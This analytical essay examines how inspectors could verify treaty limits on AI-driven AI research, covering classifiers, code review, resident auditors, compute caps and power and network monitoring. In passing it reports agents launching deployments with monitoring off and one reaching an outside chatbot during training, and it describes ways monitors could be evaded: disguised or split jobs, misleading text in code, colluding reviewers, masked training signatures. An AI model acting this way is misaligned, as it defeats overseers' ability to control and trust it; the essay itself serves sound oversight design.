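Even if a use restriction defines AI research carefully, an inspector has to find out what the company's models did. The agent that spent the night speeding up a training routine would have left records in several places. The session log contains the engineer's request, the agent's commands and replies, and the model's name, which shows whether the model was old enough for research under the nine-month rule. The code repository holds the rewritten routine and the name of whoever approved it. The cluster's job records list forty short runs on 64 chips, and the experiment tracker has their results. If the company adopts the faster routine, it will appear in the next model's training code. The inspector can also ask the engineer what the agent was supposed to do.

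Any one source of evidence can mislead an inspector. An engineer can describe research as maintenance, and a job record shows that chips were busy but not why. It is much harder to falsify every source consistently. If the repository contains a new training routine that no session log accounts for, either a person wrote it by hand or an agent worked outside the logs, and the inspector can ask which.

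### The 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research and sorts them by target. These restrictions also cover research by people, so some of the checks go further than a restriction on model use needs.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors, staff attestations, records on request |
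| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, classification of inference, approved-model lists |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for model weights, algorithms and data |

The checks in each group are listed from highest to lowest priority, according to Scher's informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Code review and resident auditors come first in the group for declared organisations. Among the checks on chips, classification of inference comes second and approved-model lists come last.

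Some of the mechanisms need no new technology. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent cheat, but it would at least increase the number of people who have to lie. Rewards for whistleblowers would give some of those people a reason to tell the truth. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

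### More text than anyone can read

An inspector can't simply read the session logs. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that a frontier reasoning model on recent Nvidia hardware produces about 1,000 tokens a second. At that speed, ten thousand agents produce about 860 billion tokens a day. A thousand people who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week can read 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day. The agents therefore write roughly ten thousand times as much as these people can read. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity has, about 3.3-fold a year, and the number of readers stays the same, the ratio reaches a million in four years.

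The speed Lermen assumes is probably too high for an average over a whole project. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in the mathematics of fluids, and that the agents generated 130 billion tokens. That comes to 41 tokens a second per agent, about 1/24 of the speed Lermen assumes.

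Anthropic reported having about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, more than in either example. At OpenAI's measured rate, they would write around 10¹¹ tokens a day, and a thousand full-time readers could cover about a thousandth of that. At Lermen's rate, they would write 2.6 × 10¹² tokens a day. At any plausible rate, people can read only what software selects for them.

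The companies already work this way. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, about 100,000 a week, and people review about 50 of those. A person therefore looks at roughly one transcript in every one to two million. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, reviewing them at that pace would take nearly two years, though the company could presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency.

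Reading randomly chosen sessions helps only if breaches are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives a formula for the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure. If a share f of the items are bad and the failures are independent, a 90% chance of finding one requires ln(0.1) / ln(1 − f) checks, which is 9 when a quarter of the items are bad and 45 when 5% are. If one session in 10,000 breaks the rule, the same formula gives about 23,000 checks. Inspectors could discover by sampling that a company was routinely ignoring a ban, but they would almost certainly miss a small team that broke it occasionally.

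### Classifying what models read and write

An inference classifier is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads prompts, tool commands and replies and flags sessions that look like forbidden research. It is the most direct check on a use restriction because it examines the use itself. If it flags nothing, that shows only that the sessions it read didn't look like AI research. It may not have read every session, and a company that wants to cheat can disguise the work, for example by relabelling a training routine as payment software or splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces.

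Such classifiers already exist, both for blocking customers' misuse and for watching internal agents. Scher expects that adding AI research to the forbidden subjects would be easy, but that proving to outsiders that the monitoring is comprehensive would be hard. The companies' own disclosures suggest the same. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's coverage figures apply to its most-used internal platform and that OpenAI monitors "most" deployment settings. OpenAI's agents have also launched deployments with the monitoring switched off. To check coverage, inspectors would have to compare the classifier's records with an independent count of the computing done, which would be part of the checks on compute.

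The classifier has to be more accurate under a complete ban, where every missed session is an undetected breach, than under a ration, where much of the research is legal and the classifier is used to estimate the total. If tests show that it misses 10% of research sessions, inspectors can adjust the total to match, but this doesn't correct for sessions that someone has disguised.

Inspectors could measure the miss rate by planting forbidden sessions and counting how many get past both the software and the human reviewers. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research propose this kind of test for sabotage and faulty code. Apollo has run versions of it on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the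 flags. These tests would probably understate the miss rate somewhat, because reviewers and models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

Detection also has to lead to action quickly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot during a training run. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. That delay hardly matters for a monthly ration of agent-hours, but it could matter a great deal for a rule meant to stop a dangerous model from altering its successor.

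### Code review that reports only violations

In Scher's version of AI-assisted code review, an AI model reads all of a company's production and research code, and possibly its experiment logs and documents too. It reports only what bears on compliance. For example, it could report that a file implements a new training algorithm without showing inspectors the algorithm. For a company whose most valuable secrets are a few hundred lines of code, this is much better than letting a foreign official read the repository.

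A clean code review shows only that the reviewer recognised no forbidden work in the submitted code. It doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent did the work, which matters under a use restriction. Reviewers would also need a record linking every change to the session that produced it, and an engineer could still get around that record by retyping an agent's suggestion.

AI code reviewers such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot already look for bugs and security holes, and developers could adapt some of them to look for violations. It is harder to make sure that the right reviewer sees all the code every time and that nobody has tricked it with misleading text in the code. A reviewing model might also have the same blind spots as the agents that wrote the code, or even cooperate with them.

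A record of the code that nobody can alter afterwards would help with coverage. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger, which would let auditors check months later that the company had not replaced the files. Scher's highest-priority check on chips would help even more. The company would submit its training code before any training run on a monitored cluster, and a reviewer would look for previously unknown methods. A team could still invent a method in secret, but the company couldn't use it in a large run on those chips without showing it to the reviewer.

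### Auditors inside the company

Software can check a file against a rule, but it is bad at detecting that a team has stopped mentioning a project, which a resident auditor might notice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes the same for high-risk AI organisations.

This idea gained support from inside the industry in September 2026, when OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. The paper suggests that governments consider requiring independent auditors or supervisors inside certain AI companies, modeled on the nuclear inspectors and the US bank regulator. It also suggests that outsiders evaluate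 models before companies deploy them internally. It says the strictest duties are most justified for companies whose models are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some meaningful threshold, which would combine a check on use with a trigger based on capability.

Bodkin and colleagues describe what auditors might do day to day. They would follow code changes, experiments, planning and the allocation of research compute, then choose a piece of work and study it without telling the team. The people responsible would get short notice of a meeting, perhaps ninety minutes long, where they would explain the design, decisions and results without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until someone could.

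Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits to stop people from losing their understanding of the research, but the audits would also suit a rule that requires humans to make decisions. An engineer who approved 400 proposals in a day is unlikely to do well when questioned about one of them. The audits would be much less useful against concealment, because auditors can only choose from the work they know about. As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no company has adopted them. An auditor needs about as much training as a new technical employee before starting.

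AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators in. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and the same internal tools as its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. But staff may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Excluding architecture leaves a serious gap, since forbidden research might produce a new one. With 30,000 agents at work, each of the six researchers would also have to monitor 5,000 of them.

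OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems. It will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. None of the claims it will examine is about how much research the models do, so even an excellent report would be little help in checking whether the company was complying with a ration.

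Independence is another problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and which already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A treaty seems to need at least that rule, because a rival government has to believe the findings.

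Auditors also depend on staff who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. An agreement would need to give staff a protected right to talk to inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly gives its inspectors the right to interview people at the sites they visit.

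### Approved models on chips

The checks described so far find a breach after it happens. An approved-model list would prevent some breaches, because chips would run only models that the authority had approved. Before loading a model, the hardware could compute a short fingerprint from the model's weights and compare it with the list. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint.

Scher has in mind a list of models that can't do forbidden research, which again requires proving what a model can't do. A use restriction could avoid this with different lists for different chips. The company's research cluster would accept only models more than nine months old, while its customer servers would also accept newer ones. The authority would need to know each model's age but not its abilities.

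The list would prove which model ran on a chip, but not what the model was used for. An approved model could still do forbidden work, and a new model on the customer servers could write research code unless a classifier also monitored those servers. Research also produces new models constantly. The overnight agent trained forty variants, each with its own fingerprint, and requiring approval for each one would halt experiments. The authority would probably have to exempt small models and agree on what counts as small.

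No such system is in use for AI models. Scher points out that AI companies' proprietary hardware and software make it hard to prove which model a chip is running. The closest precedent, the digital locks that publishers put on films and music, has a poor record. Like the classifiers, the lists would not cover chips at undeclared sites.

### What the law requires

Existing law gives inspectors little information about how companies use models internally. California and New York require safety frameworks or protocols from frontier developers, although New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to sharing safety and security reports on their models with the EU's AI Office. Chan and colleagues find that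 mandatory reporting either doesn't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or doesn't specify which indicators to report.

Pistillo and colleagues similarly find that laws in force and under discussion mostly do not require companies to disclose how much of their research they have handed to agents, or to let outsiders examine it. The White House accord only encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

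Chan and colleagues propose that companies report to governments and auditors in a standard form. The reports would cover the share of research contributions that AI produces; how spending is divided among staff, experiments and research agents; how the company decides to widen internal deployment; and any incidents. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting of a related measure, how autonomously AI carries out research tasks. Because companies would report on themselves, inspectors would still need the logs to check the figures.

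### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies' main objection to inspectors is that they might leak information. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and until early October sought strict control over what the evaluators could publish. Both companies dispute parts of that account. The measures under discussion included barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, which is sensible, and having employees watch the evaluators at work, which would discourage staff from saying anything awkward.

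The technical reply is to have software review everything so that people see very little. The reviewing model could run on the company's own servers and send out only a verdict, and both sides could inspect its code. Scher suggests that automated checks protect privacy by default and pass a case to a person only when necessary. This would work well for routine compliance but would help less when the company disputes a finding, because someone then has to look at the company's code, and the disputed files are likely to be the most secret ones. Negotiators could agree in advance on a few people whom both sides trust to look at them.

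Without such an agreement, the company can narrow the inquiry while it is under way. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's assessment of Anthropic was meant to check how much compute went to safety work, but that this check was dropped partway through. A treaty could allow redactions from the public report while giving the verification authority the full version. That would protect trade secrets from competitors, unless a government shared what its inspectors learned with its own companies.

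Reading an agent's log raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading an employee's messages, though the log also contains whatever the employee typed to the agent. Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure rooms without personal phones, and lie detectors, which scientists haven't shown to be reliable for screening. Scher warns that bad actors could use such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Chan and colleagues worry that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company except a favoured one. A use restriction has an advantage over a ban on the research because inspectors can focus on the models' sessions and leave most of the staff's work alone.

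## Limiting the compute that research runs on

To enforce a compute limit, inspectors need to know how much computation took place and roughly what it was for, but not exactly what an engineer asked an agent to do. Drafters therefore have to choose whether to measure the size of a single training run, all the computation a company uses for research, the chips its research agents run on, or the share of its chips that serve outside customers.

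### What a limit can count

The agent that spent the night on the training routine tried forty variants, each of which took only about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A cap on single training runs applies to each variant separately. A cap on all research compute adds the forty together and includes failed runs, data generation and the agent's own inference.

A cap on the agents' chips covers only inference, which uses little compute in this case. At 41 tokens a second, the average on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, an agent writes about 1.2 million tokens in eight hours. Suppose its model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, with about two operations per parameter. Generating the night's tokens then takes 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 1/3,000 of what the experiments took. Even if reading files and logs multiplied that by a hundred, inference would take only a few per cent as much compute as the experiments.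 A company with one budget for all research compute could therefore keep every agent and cut experiments instead.

A separate cap on the chips that agents run on would prevent this, but it would be close to a use restriction measured in chips, because inspectors would have to distinguish agents doing research from agents writing payment software with the same model on the same hardware.

Requiring a minimum share of compute to go to outside customers restricts research indirectly, by leaving fewer chips for it. The main advantage is that the regulator doesn't have to define AI research and only has to confirm that the customers are real.

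Governments could also restrict the supply of chips or data centres. The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof, 2026) objects that a moratorium on data centres would affect customers as much as research. It would also affect useful specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### What a limit on training runs misses

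A limit on training runs alone is the simplest to write, but it leaves most research compute unrestricted. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other research. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

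The OpenAI figure is fairly rough. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. Over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8%.

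The cost of the final runs is also an estimate, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it. Epoch estimates that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Combining the low values gives about $130 million and combining the high values gives about $1.2 billion, or 3% to 24% of the $5 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, and even at the high one, about three quarters of the spending would have gone to something other than this run.

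The percentages are also shares of spending, whereas a training limit is set in FLOP. Chips do less arithmetic per hour in experiments than in final runs, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between runs. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would correspond to about 17.5% of the operations.

A more serious problem with using the tenth to judge a training limit is that companies do many large runs besides the final ones. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the compute used to develop the speech model Moshi. The final run took between 0.9% and 15.5% of it, depending on the part of the model and the phase of training. But in the main model's pretraining, runs of more than five GPU-years (one chip working for five years, or sixty chips for a month) used 43% of the compute. A low enough cap on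 single runs would therefore affect a lot of experimentation too.

It would have less effect on the training that follows pretraining. In that phase, runs of under one GPU-year used 60% of Moshi's compute. At the chip speed in the overnight example, a GPU-year is about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The estimate that final training runs take about a tenth of research compute seems sound enough to show that a cap just below the size of the largest runs would leave most research unrestricted. It doesn't show how much research a far lower cap would restrict. A cap on run size also slows research indirectly, because many methods are only useful at large scale.

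### Thresholds on single runs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a low cap, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need neither approval nor monitoring. For models that already exist when the agreement begins, the ban on further training starts at 10²³ FLOP, because a company could otherwise add a lot of capability to a model already trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

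New training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or that of OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) would be illegal.

The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings. Less precise arithmetic lets chips do more operations a second. To prevent companies from using it to lower their compute count, inspectors would count either the total operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

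The draft would prohibit clusters larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed in the overnight example, they would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

These thresholds would allow the overnight agent's experiments, since all forty variants together used about a fourteenth of the compute at which monitoring starts. The thresholds also don't limit inference on existing models, so a company could run as many research agents as its chips allow. Scher and colleagues rely on their separate ban on research to prevent this. They acknowledge that once a model can substantially automate AI development, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. The growth in automated research since they published the draft in November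 2025 has made this gap much more pressing.

Better methods also weaken any fixed FLOP limit, because they get more capability out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a DeepSeek-R1-sized run with 2025 methods after about 15 months. After five years, it would match a run that took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. To hold capability steady, the authority would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.2 × 10²² after four. A few months later the threshold would be below 10²², where monitoring starts, so a run too small to need approval could produce a model as capable as the ones the treaty originally banned. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer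 alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

The threefold rate comes from years when research was unrestricted and training runs were growing. It would probably be lower under this treaty, especially if most of the gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. That is the draft's main justification for restricting research as well as training. The head of the treaty's technical body could also change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need the approval of a council that initially consists of the United States and China, either of which could block it.

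### Reserving chips for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project would set minimum shares of compute for certain uses instead of FLOP thresholds. In its main example, 70% of a company's compute must serve outside customers and 25% must go to published safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would use 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for safety, leaving 5,000 for everything that makes models more capable, including experiments, training runs and research agents. If the company divided those 5,000 chips as OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, about 500 would go to final training runs.

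Spillover from safety research adds to this. The group assumes a spillover rate of one-fifth, so the 25% of compute that goes to safety research is worth another 5% spent directly on capability. With the 5% that the rule leaves over, capability research gets the equivalent of 10% of the company's compute. The group notes that a 90% customer floor with no safety requirement would have the same effect in its model. The total would be 15% if the spillover rate were twice as high and 5% if there were no spillover, so the result depends as much on the assumed rate as on the 5% left over.

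Publishing research could increase the spillover further. If the extra 5% covers only what a company learns from its own safety research, three equally large companies that read each other's results could each gain up to 15%, or 20% with their own 5%. Some of the work would overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a spillover estimate for one company could still be too low for the industry.

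The group would start the safety floor at about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability. It would raise the floor once the publication rules seemed to be working. It also considers a customer floor of 100%, which would amount to a pause, since any chips customers didn't need would have to stand idle. Even then, companies could generate training data in advance, and people could keep making inference more efficient.

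The 70% floor would be a large change for Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27% went to serving paying customers. Free access took up to another 7%, by the outlet's estimate, which left at least 66%, or $5.93 billion, for training, research and internal use. Under the two floors, about $450 million would have been left for capability research. Anthropic also reported that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could probably have sold at least some of the compute that the floor barred it from using for research.

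"Serving customers" also needs a definition that settles whether free users count. If they do, a company can meet its floor by giving the model away, which is costly but keeps the chips out of research.

The floors add up to 95%, which leaves little compute for anything else. In November 2026, two members of the group published a simpler version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes a 15% cap on compute for capability research and leaves the rest free for customers, safety or other uses. The website version (Dean and Larsen, 2026) also illustrates how a company's compute might be divided before and after a reallocation, using a looser limit of about 20%.

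| Share of compute | Example before reallocation | Example after reallocation | 70% and 25% floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% | 5% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 70% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% | 25% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% | No separate share |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | None |

If idle chips counted, the floors in this example would be impossible to meet, because 70%, 25% and 7% add up to 102%. The floors would have to apply to the compute in use rather than all of a company's chips. A cap on capability research avoids this problem, since a company can leave chips idle without exceeding the cap.

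Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use it to set up something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, posted the same month, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a percentage cap to be about as good as a delay on using new models for research, or slightly better. They are unsure, and think political feasibility could decide between the two.

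A fixed share still allows research compute to grow with the company. If a company's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity has, then after two years 5% of its compute will equal 54% of its original total. Better methods add to this growth. The percentage would therefore have to fall as companies expand.

### A cap with a rising tax below it

felipecalerof would cap the amount of research compute that each company may use in a year, which avoids the problem of a growing share. Below the cap, a tax would rise with use, and small developers would pay nothing. A limit on single training runs would serve as a backstop.

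The post doesn't specify the cap or the tax rates, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the cap is 100 units a year and a unit costs $1 million before tax. The first 40 units are tax-free, the next 30 carry a 50% tax and the last 30 a 200% tax. A company that uses 90 units pays $90 million for the compute, plus $15 million in tax on the middle band and $40 million on the 20 units above it. The last unit costs $3 million, three times its untaxed price. The company will drop any experiment it values at less than that per unit, but it can still run its best ones.

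The argument for using both a cap and a tax is that they suit different kinds of harm. If harm might increase suddenly beyond some level, as with loss of control over an AI system, a cap gives certainty about the amount of research compute. If harm rises gradually, as with social disruption, a tax slows companies down without stopping their most valuable work. A tax also gives more certainty about the cost to industry, whereas a cap set too low could badly damage industry.

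The tax weakens as agents improve. Once better agents triple the value of a unit of research compute, a company that used to stop at 70 units may be willing to pay for all 100. felipecalerof considers this partly an advantage because it reduces the overhang, the unused progress in chips and methods that builds up under a limit and could cause a sudden jump when the limit ends. That view is reasonable if the aim is to moderate the pace, but only the cap would then restrain the richest companies, which are the most likely to build the most capable models.

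The backstop prevents a company from spending its whole allowance on one huge training run. It also takes effect sooner, since restrictions on research compute mainly affect models built in later years. felipecalerof would raise a company's research cap if it won approval for its case that it could manage faster progress safely. This would give companies a commercial reason to do safety work, but the cap would then depend on judgement, which a simple number was meant to avoid.

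A cap on each company's compute would constrain the leading companies first and let others catch up. It also wouldn't limit progress that spreads through published research, so felipecalerof suggests that a cap for the whole field might be necessary as well. The company cap would have to apply to the combined compute of related companies, or a developer could avoid it by splitting in two.

Drafters also have to choose a unit of compute. felipecalerof would count FLOP across all research, including failed runs. Dean and Larsen would have companies log GPU-hours for every workload, weighted by chip type. GPU-hours are the stricter measure for experiments, because a chip that sits idle until a failed job restarts adds hours but performs few operations.

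### Computation that is hard to classify

The largest gap in a limit that counts only training is the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and a company trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. By the usual rules of thumb, generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Generating the data takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and training on it takes 6 × 10²². The limit would miss more than three quarters of the total computation.

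The definition in Scher and colleagues' draft probably covers practice answers generated within a reinforcement learning run, but it is less clear whether it covers data that a company generates separately and stores. felipecalerof proposes a broader principle, which would count any compute or paid model access that the company controls and whose output benefits its research. This includes the trillion tokens, even if the company buys the model access from someone else. It doesn't obviously include finished data that an independent supplier generates on its own initiative, which may be why the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying such data.

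Customer logs are harder to classify because the computation that produces them serves a customer first. If a company devotes 70% of its compute to customers and trains on a tenth of those sessions, the sessions represent 7% of its compute, more than the 5% it may use directly for capability. The AI Futures Project's solution was to ban training on customer data. The later example by Larsen and Dean seems more flexible, since its 66% for capability appears to include about two percentage points of customer traffic that the company trains on. A company could then use customer data if it counted the computation toward its research allowance.

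This seems better than a complete ban because the logs are so useful. As with synthetic data under a use restriction, the rule would have to apply when the data enters training and cover logs from before the limit began. It would also need to prevent companies from saving up logs to use when the limit ends, or those logs would have to be accepted as part of the overhang.

Internal use unrelated to research raises the opposite problem. If the finance department used a model to check invoices, this wouldn't count as research compute under felipecalerof's principle, because the output doesn't help research. But it serves neither an outside customer nor published safety research, so under the 70% and 25% floors it would come out of the 5% left for capability, and the finance department would compete with the research team for chips.

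An exemption for ordinary internal work would fix that, but inspectors would then need to check what internal sessions are for, which a customer floor was supposed to make unnecessary. The principle that counts anything whose output benefits research "in some way" is also so broad that it could cover an agent that schedules the researchers' meetings.

A small fixed allowance for internal work, perhaps 2% of compute, would be simpler. The company could use it for anything, including research, and inspectors wouldn't have to classify the work. That would raise the share available for capability research from 5% to at most 7%, or from 10% to 12% with the assumed spillover from safety research. Negotiators could offset this by raising the customer floor slightly, which is probably easier than agreeing on whether internal uses such as checking invoices count as AI research.

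## Checking a limit on compute

The amount of computing a company does is easier to establish than a model's abilities, because large-scale computing takes a huge amount of equipment. A copy of a model fits on a few hard drives, but a data centre with 100,000 AI chips draws about 110 megawatts, assuming 1.1 kilowatts per chip as in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Anthropic expects frontier training to need 5-gigawatt data centres in 2028. Sites that large are hard to hide from satellites or the electricity grid. Few companies can make the chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the supply chain as narrow and suitable for monitoring.

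Inspectors could check a limit on the total number of chips just by counting them. A limit on research compute restricts how a company uses its chips rather than how many it has, so inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing.

### Counting chips and visiting sites

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Inspectors would start from each company's declaration, visit the sites to count the chips, and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They would also track new chips from the factory. Governments could begin this immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

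Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. So the method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

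Inspectors can't ignore small sites, because developers can spread one training run across several of them. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that might need monitoring. The later draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers sites with as few as 16 H100s. The lower number makes more sense for a limit on research, since the agent that worked overnight on the training routine used only 64 chips.

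### Accounting for chip-hours

Once inspectors know how many chips a company has, they can compare the hours those chips could have run with the hours the company declares. This is called compute accounting. The company keeps a register of what each chip did, and inspectors check the entries and work out whether the unexplained hours are enough to break the limit.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and inspectors can account for 95% of them. The remaining 360,000 chip-hours could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP at the speed in the overnight example. The draft treaty's ban on training runs starts at twice that amount, 10²⁴ FLOP, so the inspectors can rule out a run of that size within the month. But the overnight experiments took only 512 chip-hours, so the company could repeat them about 700 times with the chip-hours that inspectors can't account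 for. If the company is allowed to use 5% of its compute for capability research, it could use the unaccounted 5% to do twice as much as the limit permits.

Inspectors also need a measurement that doesn't come from the company's own register. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using power meters to estimate total computing, then checking that the declared work adds up to that total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the hidden computation consistent with a given power reading. These methods suit a compute limit because they concern the amount of computing rather than the type.

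### Telling training from inference

Network traffic is the clearest difference between training a model and serving it to customers. In a large training run, many copies of the model process different data and exchange weight updates after each step. Copies that serve customers don't need to exchange data with each other.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the traffic needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In training, one set of changes to the parameters takes up about 1.34 terabytes, so a machine that sends and receives a set every ten seconds moves about 270 gigabytes a second. A 72-chip machine serving the same model might produce 720,000 tokens a second, or 1.4 megabytes a second at two bytes per token. In this example, training needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic as serving.

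They also tested a traffic monitor on two machines with two chips each. Training moved one to three gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest of the inference tasks to their proposed limit of one megabyte a second, with peaks of 700 kilobytes. They then tried DiLoCo, a training method that shares changes between machines much less often. It cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its bursts were still easy to spot.

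Training also has a distinctive pattern of power use. About once a second, the chips go from drawing a lot of power together to drawing less while they exchange results. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a simulated power meter at the edge of a data centre could detect this rhythm. With five minutes of readings, taken only twice a second, their detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The strongest disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught at least 87% of those runs over a day. However, the data were all simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study that offers some support from real data centres. It found that synchronised peaks left training clusters with only about 3% spare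 power capacity, compared with 21% for inference.

Measurements closer to the chip are more precise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, recorded the current during permitted work, and built a detector that flags anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The weak point is the recording, because the detector can learn to accept training if the company secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level completely hid one kind of disguised training run.

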